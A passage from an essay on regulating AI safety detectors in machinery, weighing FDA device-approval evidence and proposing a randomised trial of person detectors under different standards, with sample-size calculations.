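The findings are also about mature products. The FDA relaxed the rules for devices it already considered well understood, and Rogers estimates that this improves safety only once a type of device has been on the market for about 30 years in the first group and 63 in the second. Few AI devices are close to that old. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler described the safety results for the first group in an earlier version of Rogers's paper as mixed and somewhat noisy. Those results are too uncertain to justify lighter rules for a new detector.

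Rogers also cites a survey that put the average cost of the 510(k) route at $24 million, with a ten-month delay, and the strictest route at $75 million. The 204 firms surveyed were mostly young, reported their own costs, and had an interest in cheaper approval. The totals probably include tests that a careful firm would have done anyway, so they don't show how much firms spent on paperwork.

It is even harder to tell whether paperwork takes engineers away from safety work. After the move to minimal rules, patents for a given type of device became roughly twice as likely to emphasise safety. Engineers may have had more time for such work, but the greater threat of lawsuits would also explain the increase. Paperwork can also be useful, since a developer who has to record which clothing the training images contain may notice that there are no winter coats.

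### A study that could separate rules from skill

Researchers could run a similar experiment with person detectors. They would first test each team's current detector on secret warehouse scenes, to measure the team's skill before any new rules applied. They would then assign the teams at random to one of three groups for their next version:

- Teams in the first group carry on as usual.
- Teams in the second follow a written standard based on AMLAS, the York method for building safety cases, and check their own compliance.
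- Teams in the third follow the same standard, and an outside assessor can refuse to approve their work.

A year later, the researchers would test the new detectors on fresh scenes. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the standard, and comparing the last two would show what the assessor adds. The researchers could also use the first round of tests to check the workshop participants' claim about the best teams. The claim would be correct if those teams improved equally in all three groups while weaker teams improved only with a standard or an assessor.

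Half of the scenes should contain hazards that the standard names, such as reflective vests, and half should contain hazards it does not name. A team that improves only on the named hazards has learned to pass the test. The researchers should also record working hours and launch dates, so that they can compare any improvement with the extra work and delay it required.

For two groups, the number of teams needed in each is roughly

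n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the effect the study should be able to detect and σ is how much teams' results vary for other reasons, both on a logarithmic scale. The two numbers in brackets correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a one-fifth reduction in the number of people the detectors miss, δ is 0.223. If σ is 0.3, each group needs 29 teams, or 87 in all. There may not be that many forklift makers, but the study could include teams that build detectors for robot arms, cranes and farm machines.

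Counting injuries instead would take far longer. To detect a reduction of one-fifth, the researchers would need about 630 injuries across two equal groups. At three injuries per 1,000 trucks, the rate in the earlier two-camera example, they would need more than 200,000 trucks. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, considers linking software standards directly to accidents infeasible and proposes measuring how much the standards reduce uncertainty. Experts could first judge on paper whether a standard's stricter levels remove more doubt than its lower ones. McDermid suspects that some standards would fail even this test.

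Recruitment would be the hardest part. Companies may not want outsiders to see their failures, and those that volunteer may be better than average. Graydon and Holloway suggest a trusted intermediary who could anonymise the data. A regulator could attract more companies by accepting the results as part of an application for approval. Regulators have taken part in such research before. Arnold Ventures, an American foundation, describes a large randomised trial of federal inspections at hazardous workplaces.

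The study would also have to start soon, because the EU's robustness requirements for AI in machinery are due to apply from August 2028. After that, no team that sells new safety detectors in Europe could join the control group, which carries on as usual.
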